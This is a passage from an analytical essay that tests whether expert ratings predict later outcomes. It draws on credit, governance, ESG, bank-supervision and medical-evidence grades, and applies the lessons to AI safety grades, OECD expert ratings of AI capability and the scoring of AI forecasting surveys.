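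In 2009 the default rate still rose with every step down from AA, so the order of the grades held through the recession. But the long-run average default rate for B would have been a very poor forecast for both 2007 and 2009. The long-run averages also change. Sheridan gives the five-year default rate for BBB- as 2.31% in S&P's figures to 2025, compared with 3.44% in those to 2019. Defaults fell by another 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*.

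Unlike S&P, banks attach a default probability to each of their internal ratings, so outsiders can test calibration directly. Global Credit Data's *Large Corporates PD and Default Rate Report 2025* (2025) compares these probabilities with observed default rates from 2007 to 2024, using ratings from more than 50 banks. The probabilities are "through the cycle", meaning that they are supposed to match the average default rate over good and bad years rather than the rate in any one year. Testing them therefore takes at least one full business cycle.

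### Why mortgage ratings failed

The agencies did far worse with securities backed by American home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P estimated that an AAA-rated collateralised debt obligation (a security built from pieces of other debts) had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted.

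To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools many home loans and sells claims on the payments, ranked by priority. Junior claims take the first losses, so senior claims lose money only if the losses are very large. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 7.5% chance of default, and the senior claim loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 70,000, which seems to justify an AAA rating.

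Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. Each loan has a 30% chance of default if they fall and a 5% chance if they hold up. The average risk per loan is still 7.5%. But if prices fall, more than 20 loans will almost certainly default, so the risk to the senior claim is now about 1 in 10. Someone who estimated the average risk of the loans perfectly could still be wrong about the security's risk by a factor of nearly 7,000.

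Correlated losses can therefore explain an error of almost any size. The novelty of these securities helps explain why the raters didn't catch it. S&P had seen corporate borrowers go through several recessions, but the record for these securities came from years of mostly rising house prices and contained little information about a nationwide fall. Having many securities didn't make the record more informative, because they all depended on the same housing market.

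The remaining possible explanation is how the agencies are paid. S&P discloses that issuers or underwriters normally pay for its ratings. Calomiris and Mason (2010) discuss such conflicts of interest as a source of inflated ratings, and doubt that competition alone would solve the problem. But companies also pay for their corporate ratings, which ranked borrowers well, so payment alone can't explain the failure. The pressure to rate generously was probably greater with mortgage securities, because a few large banks brought the agencies a great deal of business and could take it elsewhere.

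Griffin and Tang (2012) provide more direct evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* They examined 916 collateralised debt obligations and found that a leading agency often departed from its own model in the issuer's favour. The securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. This doesn't prove that fees caused the adjustments, but an honest mistake about house prices can't easily explain the pattern on its own.

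Corporate ratings could have had this bias despite their good record. If an agency had raised every company by one grade to please its customers, the companies' order and the accuracy ratio would have barely changed. Only a check against stated probabilities could reveal such inflation.

### Ratings of corporate conduct

Commercial governance ratings are closer to AI safety grades than credit ratings are, because they judge how well a company is run rather than whether it can pay its debts. Investors use them to try to avoid scandals and poor performance. In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested these ratings and concluded that they did not give shareholders useful information.

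*How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes a study of more than 15,000 ratings of 6,827 companies by four firms from late 2005 to early 2007. The researchers compared the ratings with five later outcomes, including corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits and return on assets. They found only a "tenuous link" between the ratings and these outcomes.

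The governance ratings' failure is much more informative than a failed test on nine AI developers would be, because they were tested on enough companies to detect even modest predictive power. If a rater covered 3,000 companies and 5% of them later had to correct their accounts, an AUC of 0.55 would distinguish the ratings from chance. If three of nine AI developers had an incident, the AUC would have to be at least 0.94. That allows only one wrongly ordered pair among the 18 that match a developer that had an incident with one that didn't.

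The ratings can still be defended on the grounds that they covered less than two years, and good governance may take longer to improve results. Lawsuits and corrected accounts also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a well-run company might be quicker to correct its own accounts. But raters who sell their grades to investors can't easily defend them by saying they only describe conduct.

Larcker also doubted the method, asking whether governance can be measured "without even talking to the companies being rated." The raters used different information and scales. Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* notes that Audit Integrity relied mainly on financial statements, and that the raters' scales included letter grades and numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100.

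Rating agencies disagree on sustainability (ESG) ratings, which cover a company's environmental and social record and its governance. MIT Sloan reports an average correlation of 0.61 between the ESG ratings of five agencies, compared with 0.99 between the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement among six agencies to three sources. Scope is the set of topics an agency covers, which may or may not include lobbying. Measurement is how it assesses each topic, so one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weight is how much each topic counts towards the total. To separate these sources, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories.

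In an invented example, one agency gives a company 80 for labour practices and 60 for emissions, for an average of 70. Another gives it 50 for labour practices, 60 for emissions and 40 for lobbying, for an average of 50. If the second agency left out lobbying, its average would be 55, so scope accounts for 5 of the 20 points between them. The other 15 come from measurement, because the agencies score labour practices differently. Weight contributes nothing because both agencies count their topics equally.

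In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. This suggests that letting readers choose their own weights, a common remedy for disputed ratings, would leave most of the disagreement. A halo effect caused part of the disagreement over measurement. AI safety experts who give one letter grade for a whole domain seem at least as prone to this effect as analysts who score hundreds of indicators.

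The ratings have some value despite the disagreement. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that they contain a real signal, especially about stock returns, though with a lot of noise. Random noise in a rating multiplies its correlation with any outcome by the square root of the rating's reliability. If the reliability of a typical agency's rating is 0.61, the correlation would shrink to 0.78 of its true value. Noise of that size would hide a weak relationship in a small sample, but it wouldn't eliminate a strong one.

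A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreement on what a sustainability rating should predict. Berg (2025), a short summary of the *Aggregate Confusion* research, says that sustainability ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome and will therefore continue to diverge. Two credit analysts who disagree about a company will eventually find out who was closer, but that may never happen when one sustainability analyst cares about carbon and another about working conditions.

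### Bank supervisors' ratings

American bank supervisors give every bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They call it CAMELS, after the six things they examine: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners visit the bank and can inspect its loan files, so they see far more than the public does.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies these ratings for about 10,000 banks from 2000 to 2023. Around 550 of the banks failed. The table shows how the ratings were distributed.

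| CAMELS rating | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Banks rated 1 or 2 had almost no chance of failing in the next three years, compared with a 6% chance for banks rated 4 and 30% for those rated 5. Over one year, the AUC was 0.96. The difference in risk between adjacent ratings grows towards the bottom of the scale, as it does in credit ratings. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures*, likewise found that a downgrade raised the risk of failure more if the bank was already weak.

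Even an AUC of 0.96 leaves many false alarms. Correia and colleagues report that the ratings can identify about 75% of failures while wrongly flagging less than 1% of surviving banks. Suppose 30 of 10,000 banks fail in a year. Supervisors would catch 22 or 23 of them but could also flag nearly 100 banks that survive, so most of the flagged banks would be false alarms. That is probably acceptable if flagged banks only get another visit from an examiner, but much less so if they are closed.

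CAMELS ratings predicted failure less well over longer horizons. Banks that failed within five years still had a 1 or a 2 in 52% of their ratings. At these horizons, simple measures from the banks' published accounts predicted failure better than CAMELS, even though examiners had access to confidential files.

Individual ratings also go out of date quickly. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used public accounting data. The ratings began to lose information after two quarters, and by the third quarter the model usually predicted bank survival better. In Correia and colleagues' data, the average gap between examinations was 415 days, so a typical rating would be more than two quarters old for over half the time it was in use. Supervisors partly compensate by examining troubled banks more often, and the average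 gap for banks in their last year was 177 days.

American Banker's *It's Time to Kill CAMELS* describes how quickly Bank of Clark County deteriorated. The bank's ratings were strong, including at a full examination in June 2007, but by November 2008 nearly all of them were 5. The bank closed two months later, costing the insurance fund $131 million. The article calls this pattern typical of failed banks and concludes that the rating system is useless, but it considers only banks that failed, not the many with strong ratings that survived.

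Silicon Valley Bank is a better example of what the ratings can miss. It was rated 2 when it failed in March 2023 after a sudden run by its depositors. Most of the failures in the record followed years of mounting loan losses, which examiners know how to find, so a rating that works well for those failures may give little warning of a fast one.

The good short-term record is also partly due to supervisors' own decisions. They issue the ratings and usually decide when a failing bank closes, so they help to bring about the event that the ratings predict. Correia and colleagues measured a related effect during the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks alternated between state examiners and stricter federal ones, so which kind a bank had early in the crisis was largely random. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%.

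Ratings can also prevent the event they predict. If a rating of 4 leads examiners to stop a bank from paying dividends and the bank survives, the rating looks like a false alarm although it may have saved the bank. The 6% observed for that rating applies to banks under supervision, and nobody knows what would have happened to them without supervision.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, complains in *Shifting Sands in Supervision* that the management score is uniquely subjective and counts for too much in the overall rating. The institute has an obvious interest in weaker supervision, but its complaint would apply more strongly to AI safety grades, which consist almost entirely of judgements about management.

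### Grades for medical evidence

GRADE is a system for rating how far doctors can trust an estimate of a treatment's effect, usually as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients. Early guidance defined "high" to mean that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, which is close to a forecast but has no numerical probability or deadline.

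In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016), Gartlehner and colleagues tested how well evidence grades predict whether an estimate will remain stable. They started with treatment effects backed by high-quality evidence, according to reviews by Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical research. From these they prepared 160 documents that represented different levels of evidence, as if reviewers were assessing the question at an earlier stage. Professional reviewers graded each document, and the researchers checked whether its estimate agreed with the one from the full evidence.

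The researchers took the expected stability of each grade from an international survey of people who write or use such reviews. Estimates graded high were less stable than those people expected, and estimates graded low or insufficient (the bottom category in the American version they tested) were more stable. The AUC was between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stability, and the uncertainty ranges included or touched 0.5. This is about as poor as the invented Lima panel's 0.55, but the Lima panel at least gave its three grades similar probabilities, whereas readers of GRADE expected the categories to differ a great deal.

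The study's design may have made the grading system look worse than it is. All the questions had eventually attracted high-quality evidence, and early estimates that prompt a series of good trials may be unusually sound. A sample that included abandoned treatments might have shown a larger difference between high and low grades. One could also defend a low grade as an expression of doubt about an estimate rather than a prediction that it will change, since a weak study can be right by luck.

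That defence doesn't explain "high", which does amount to a claim of stability. The survey also shows that users took every category to imply some likelihood of change. GRADE might still be a good checklist of flaws in medical research, but a doctor who took "high" to mean that the answer was settled would be wrong more often than expected.

### When do grades predict?

The table compares the systems on four conditions that ought to matter.

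| Ratings | Cases | Outcome event | Speed of feedback | Private information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (S&P Global) | About 196,500 company-years, 2,957 defaults | Default, fairly clear | Months to years | Some, from borrowers | AUC 0.91 over one year |
| Governance (Daines and colleagues) | Over 15,000 ratings of 6,827 companies | Corrected accounts and lawsuits fairly clear, performance less so | A year or more | Little | Tenuous link |
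| Sustainability (Berg and colleagues) | Six agencies compared | None agreed | None for the rating as a whole | Varies | Agencies disagree |
| CAMELS (Correia and colleagues) | About 10,000 banks, 550 failures | Closure, clear but partly the raters' decision | Months to years | Extensive | AUC 0.96 over one year |
| GRADE (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 160 documents | Stable estimate, depends on definition | Often years | Little | AUC 0.56 to 0.58 |

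The two systems with good records do well on nearly every condition, so the table can't show which condition is responsible, but some details narrow it down. Governance ratings predicted little despite having thousands of cases and at least two fairly clear events, so a large sample isn't enough to make grades work, though it does make it possible to test them. Private information is clearly useful to bank examiners, yet Cole and Gunther's model, using only public accounts, beat a nine-month-old examination. S&P says it performs no audit and has no duty to verify the information it receives.

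How close the raters' evidence is to the event seems to matter most. A bank fails when its capital runs out, and examiners measure that capital. Companies usually default after their cash and credit have been shrinking for some time, and analysts can watch this happen. Governance raters look at practices such as board independence, which are several uncertain steps removed from a company having to correct its accounts. This would also explain why credit and bank ratings predict less well over longer horizons, when the trouble doesn't yet show on the balance sheet.

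On this test, AI safety grades look much more like governance ratings than credit ratings. The graders read policies, survey answers and published test results. A good whistleblowing policy may well make a serious incident less likely, but there are many steps between the two. The graders also have no agreed event to predict. They can have conflicts of interest too, as when SaferAI graded a framework it had helped write.

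Prediction is in some ways harder for AI grades than it was for any of these systems. There are far fewer companies, and their models change much faster than most banks do. CAMELS ratings began to become outdated after two quarters, which is about the time between editions of the index, and a developer may release several new models in that time. A more capable model may also fail in ways that no earlier model could, whereas a bank examiner can assume that the causes of failure will stay roughly the same from one year to the next.

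AI developers also don't have a clear equivalent of falling capital. Near misses or failed safety tests might serve as warning signs, but a serious incident could come from a single careless deployment at a company that looked healthy the week before. Such an incident would be more like the run on Silicon Valley Bank than a typical bank failure. The AI grades should be easier to interpret than CAMELS in one respect. The Future of Life Institute can't close a company, so a bad grade is less likely to cause the failure it seems to predict.

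The mortgage ratings are the most worrying precedent, because one hidden flaw in shared software or training methods could affect several AI developers at once. Experts might grade companies for years and estimate ordinary incidents accurately, yet still have no evidence about failures that affect many developers at the same time.

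## How have expert ratings of AI capability compared with later performance?

An AI system's abilities should be easier to check than a company's conduct, since anyone with access to the system can give it a task and see whether it succeeds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected expert ratings that can be checked this way. For studies in 2016 and 2021, it asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer each question in PIAAC (the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies), its test of adults' reading and number skills.

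The questions imitate everyday tasks. One literacy question shows a short newspaper article with two bar charts and asks for two countries whose values fall within a given range. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much she can claim for her last trip.

### How the experts rated AI

The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* describes both rounds. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve each question. In 2021, a panel of 11, including six from the first, used a five-point scale from 0% (confident that AI cannot solve the question) to 100% (confident that it can). Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later also rated the numeracy questions.

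To compare the two years, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes. It left out the Maybes and used the majority answer to each question. The table shows the share of questions that AI could answer according to these majorities. The numeracy ratings and the numbers of questions come from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*.

| Difficulty | Literacy questions | Literacy, 2016 | Literacy, 2021 | Numeracy questions | Numeracy, 2021 |
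|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 9 | 67% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 21 | 75% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 20 | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 6 | 40% |
| All | 57 | 55% | 80% | 56 | 66% |

The experts' literacy rating rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. This makes sense, because large pre-trained language models arrived in 2018. A change of panel doesn't explain the rise, since the six experts who took part both times went from 48% to 85%. But the rise shows only that the experts noticed the progress. It doesn't show that either rating was accurate, because nobody gave the questions to an AI system in either year.

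### Why the numeracy ratings fell

According to the experts' majority ratings, AI got worse at numeracy between 2016 and 2021, by 14 percentage points overall and 35 points on the hardest questions. The OECD calls this decline implausible. The hardest category is also small, and its 40% in the table is two of the five questions on which the experts reached a majority.

The ratings from the six returning experts show what went wrong. The table gives each expert's average numeracy rating, counting Yes as 100% and No as 0%.

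| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one that could handle all kinds of numeracy problems as flexibly as a person. He did not think AI had become worse at arithmetic. The average of the other five rose from 56% to 80%.

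Many of the other experts were divided in the same way. Their instructions were to imagine one system for the whole test, which developers could adapt from existing techniques within a year for no more than $1 million. Some experts treated each question as a narrow problem and considered whether enough training data would solve it, while others considered whether AI could reason mathematically in general. Five of the 15 experts had average ratings of 20% or less, and four had averages of 80% or more.

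At least two-thirds of the experts agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. The average majority in numeracy was 62%. About 13 of the 15 experts took a side on a typical question, and 13 people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 61%. The numeracy majorities therefore show almost no agreement beyond chance, although each expert may have been quite consistent.

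The experts were also more confident about numeracy than about literacy. Only 12% of their numeracy answers were Maybe or Don't know, compared with 20% for literacy. Such wide disagreement among confident experts may only mean that they interpreted the questions differently. If they interpreted them the same way, it would normally mean that several were badly miscalibrated, since an AI system can either answer a question or not.

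The OECD tried to fix this for the four specialists in mathematical reasoning by giving them more information about the test and replacing the $1 million budget with the resources of a major commercial project. The specialists found the task clear, but one still gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ratings and two were in between. In discussion, however, they largely agreed that AI was close to solving the test. Their ratings differed because they had assumed time horizons a few months apart. The three more optimistic specialists gave credit for what a year of engineering would probably achieve, while the pessimist rated the techniques that existed that day, although he too expected AI to solve the test within a year.

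### The untested forecast for 2026

In 2016 the OECD asked only Davis, Forbus and Graesser, the three experts most sceptical about numeracy, to forecast how AI would do in 2026. Their majorities implied that AI would solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. In 2021 all 11 members of the panel made forecasts for 2026, and their majorities implied that AI would solve every question in both tests. The four specialists also expected AI to solve the whole numeracy test.

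Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on the PIAAC questions, so this forecast has not been directly tested.

The 100% forecast also doesn't show how confident the experts were, because it comes from counting majorities. If every expert had rated every literacy question at 75%, the majority rule would still have produced a forecast that AI would solve all 57 questions. But if the experts meant a 75% chance of success on each question, they would expect AI to solve only about 43. Tests of the forecast should therefore score the individual ratings as well as the overall forecast.

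A direct test could confirm the forecast more easily than refute it. If an ordinary language model answered every question correctly, the experts would clearly have been right. But if it missed ten, they could reply that they had allowed for a year of adaptation, and that nobody had spent a year or $1 million on those ten questions.

The closest evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the average student in reading and science. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the questions correctly in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% correctly in March 2023, while students averaged 51%.

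These results fit the 2021 literacy ratings better than the numeracy ratings. The experts had rated AI well above the average adult in literacy (80% against 50%) and somewhat above in numeracy (66% against 57%). More than a year later, GPT-4 still scored below the average student in PISA mathematics. This suggests that the majority ratings for numeracy were too high for general-purpose models. However, PISA uses different questions from the test the experts rated, and they had assumed a system adapted to that test.

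The difficulty may have been with spatial and geometric reasoning. The later *PISA-Bench* (2025) gave vision-language models, which process images as well as text, 122 examples based on PISA questions, in six languages, and found error rates between 50% and 79% on this kind of reasoning. Many PIAAC numeracy questions also use graphs, maps and pictures, and the experts agreed in 2021 that AI still had difficulty with charts and images. But newer models have replaced those of October 2025, so these error rates are weak evidence of performance at the end of 2026. The literacy forecast looks plausible to me, and numeracy questions with diagrams are the most likely exceptions, but my expectation is a poor substitute for a test.

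### The AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025 the OECD published a much broader set of ratings, the AI Capability Indicators, which place AI on nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, while AI at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The group used tests where good ones existed and relied on expert judgement elsewhere.

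The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. The table follows the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models, at the lower edge of the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs, for example for planning logistics |
| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero |
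| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

No single system earned all nine ratings. Language models reached only level 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates them at level 1 for problem solving because they hallucinated and were brittle. A reader who read the table as a profile of ChatGPT would overrate it on both scales.

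All nine ratings are 2 or 3, partly because the group built the scales by putting what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The ratings therefore can't show that AI was "about halfway" to human ability.

These ratings are harder to test against later results than the PIAAC ratings because the OECD gives two different rules for reaching a level. In its overview, it says a system must reliably show most aspects of the level. In its description of the method, it says AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level. GPT-4o reached level 3 for language under the first rule, but it would probably have missed that level under the second because it could not learn dynamically and struggled with analytical reasoning.

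Each level also combines several abilities that may develop at different speeds. The OECD's full description of level 3 for problem solving includes word problems like those on standardised tests, as well as moral reasoning and working out people's intentions. A model that solved every word problem but often misread people would meet only part of the description. For language, dialogue is a typical task at level 4, but ChatGPT was already holding dialogues when the experts placed it at the bottom of level 3. Level 4 also requires a form of continuous learning, which a dialogue test would not measure.

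An AI system's rating can depend on the choice of scale, as the treatment of hallucination shows. On the OECD's knowledge scale, AI stops hallucinating only at level 5, but on its metacognition scale, AI should critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3. If developers solved hallucination, two groups of experts using different scales could rate the same improvement two levels apart. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

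The ratings are now badly out of date. The experts considered an early preview of o1, one of OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, and left o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to the next edition. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but in June 2026 the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project announced no revised ratings. Without a second set of ratings on the same scales, nobody can tell whether the experts would now rate language models a level higher, or whether they would agree with one another.

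### Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song that reaches the top forty. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. Unlike the PIAAC panel, they gave probabilities that others could score directly.

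*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked the median forecasts about six and a half years after the survey. Levermore estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that ten had happened. On this count, the researchers were roughly right about the overall pace of progress.

He also calculated a Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, and compared it with the scores the researchers would have received if all their dates had been earlier or later.

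| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 |
| All dates 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| All dates 1.2 times closer | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The post's summary swaps 0.26 and 0.27, but the actual forecasts did best either way. The shuffled forecasts did worst, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would achieve first, although Levermore tried only one random shuffle. He judged that AI advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

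The comparison with shifted dates is weaker than it looks, because Levermore rounded the forecasts. He scored them at five and a half years, so if the researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast as 10%. Many of the dates were at the five-year mark. Multiplying a five-year date by 1.2 moves it to six years, past the scoring date, so a 50% forecast then counts as 10%. This rounding probably caused part of the jump from 0.19 to 0.25.

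The rounding also makes the researchers look too cautious. Levermore counted 24 forecasts as 10%, seven as 50% and one as 90%. A score of 0.19 with ten milestones met implies that four or five of the 24 forecasts counted as 10% came true, compared with an expected 2.4. But many of those 24 were higher than 10% before rounding. Levermore's rough guesses at the unrounded probabilities give an expected number of about four, close to the four or five implied by the score.

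The researchers' Brier score of 0.19 is better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, but 0.25 is easy to beat. If ten of the 32 milestones happened, giving each one the base rate of 31% would have scored 0.215. The researchers' score is about 12% lower than that, although nobody knew the base rate in 2016.

### How one vague milestone changes the score

Another version of Levermore's analysis gives a Brier score of 0.21 instead of 0.19, which would cut the skill score from 12% to about 2%. A single milestone could cause this difference. If a judge changes the result of a milestone forecast at 10% from "not met" to "met", the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average across 32 forecasts.

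The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe what a laboratory could have done, so Levermore counted only milestones that someone had publicly met, and allowed a year for this. He says his count is probably conservative as a result. A task that no laboratory attempted counts as a failure of AI, even if it was well within reach.

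Levermore gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. If the true number was 15 and the five extra milestones were all among the 10% forecasts, the Brier score would be 0.31, much worse than saying 50% every time. If it was seven and the three wrongly counted as met were all in that group, the score would be 0.11, which is very good. Changing the verdict on a 50% forecast has no effect on the score. A judge with limited time should therefore spend it on the milestones that the experts thought least or most likely.

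AI Impacts' phrasing of its questions also affected the forecasts. When it asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years away, but when it asked for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%. The first forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not AI writes a hit within ten years, while the second has an error of 0.53 if it does and 0.08 if it doesn't. Levermore compared ten tasks this way and found that the second phrasing produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

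The survey also asked about the chance of each task within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Those answers need no rounding to a nearby date, so they would test the researchers more fairly than Levermore could in 2023. A judge would still have to wait until 2027 for some outcomes, because the definition of "feasible" includes an extra year. The milestones are also far from independent, since one advance in language models could affect several of them at once, just as one recession could affect many companies with a B rating.

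### From capability to jobs

The gap between what a laboratory could do and what it has done is wider when experts rate occupations. A rating may refer to any of three different outcomes: AI can do the work, employers will use it for the work, or people will lose their jobs.

How accurate experts appear depends on what a reader thinks they were claiming. Suppose experts label 50 occupations as "exposed" to AI. AI can do most of the tasks in 40 of them, employers use it for those tasks in 15, and employment falls in five. The label is right 80% of the time as a claim about capability, 30% as a claim about use and 10% as a claim about job losses.

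The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* combines the 2021 PIAAC ratings of AI with data on workers' skills to estimate how much of the workforce AI could affect. About 27% of workers use literacy skills daily and are at level 3, and another 32% use them daily and are below that level. Since the experts had placed AI at or above level 3, the OECD concluded that AI could affect the literacy tasks of 59% of the workforce.

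That doesn't mean AI could replace 59% of workers, because fewer than 1% use literacy or numeracy every day but none of eight other kinds of skill, such as organising, influencing people or physical work. More than a third combine literacy with at least five of them. The OECD also says its analysis concerns what AI can do, and that adoption depends on costs, investment, regulation and social acceptance.

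In 2026 the OECD published a measure that compares AI's ratings on the nine AI Capability Indicators with the requirements of each occupation. A smaller gap means the occupation is more exposed to AI. Administrative work and routine information processing have the smallest gaps, and jobs that require contextual judgement and responsibility have the largest. An error in one rating affects the exposure estimate for every occupation that needs that ability. If experts rated AI's language ability one level too low, for example, the measure would understate the exposure of most office jobs.

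The ILO, the UN's labour agency, reports that earlier measures of automation identified lower-skilled, routine jobs as most at risk, whereas newer measures based on AI's capabilities identify different jobs. It warns against treating any of these measures on its own as a prediction of job losses. Its research brief, *Workers’ exposure to AI*, adds that only a few countries have detailed and regularly updated information about tasks, so the brief partly describes how researchers apply one country's job descriptions to another's workers.

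*Artificial Intelligence and Employment* compared one such measure with employment growth in 23 OECD countries. The measure rates an occupation as exposed if it relies on abilities in which AI has made the most progress. Overall, exposure had no clear relationship with employment growth, but in occupations where people use computers a lot, greater exposure went with faster growth.

A reader who took "exposed" to mean "likely to shrink" would have been wrong about those occupations, but the exposure ratings may still have been right about AI's abilities. Employers may not have used AI for the tasks it could do, or they may have used it and hired more people because each worker produced more. Employment figures can't distinguish between these explanations without records of how often people in each occupation use AI and for which of the rated tasks.

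## Can a stage of AI progress be forecast and then judged?

Ratings of what AI can do now are hard to check, partly because nobody agreed beforehand who would check them or how. Experts can instead forecast which of several stages AI will have reached by a certain date, and name the judges in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done this with a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

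### Three scenarios for 2030

In the summer of 2025 the institute gave the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Each description is several paragraphs long. The table summarises the main parts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
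| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
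| Home robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, even if laws or habits stop people from using it. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional's 2025 salary and is typically at least as reliable as that professional.

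The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". It did not ask them which scenario would happen. In December 2030 the institute will put that choice to the panel and count the votes. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### Why a share of the vote is not a probability

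Murphy and colleagues originally reported these answers as chances, so that rapid progress had a 23% chance of being the closest match. But a share of the vote can be very different from a chance of winning. Pew Research Center showed 4,151 people a forecast for an imaginary election, given as either a vote share or a chance of winning. One version gave a candidate 55% of the vote, plus or minus two points. That candidate is very likely to win, so 55% would be far too low as an estimate of the chance of victory.

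*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) describes two forecasters who both expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario. One is 51% sure of this and the other is 99% sure, but both will answer 30%, so nobody can tell from the answer how sure either of them is.

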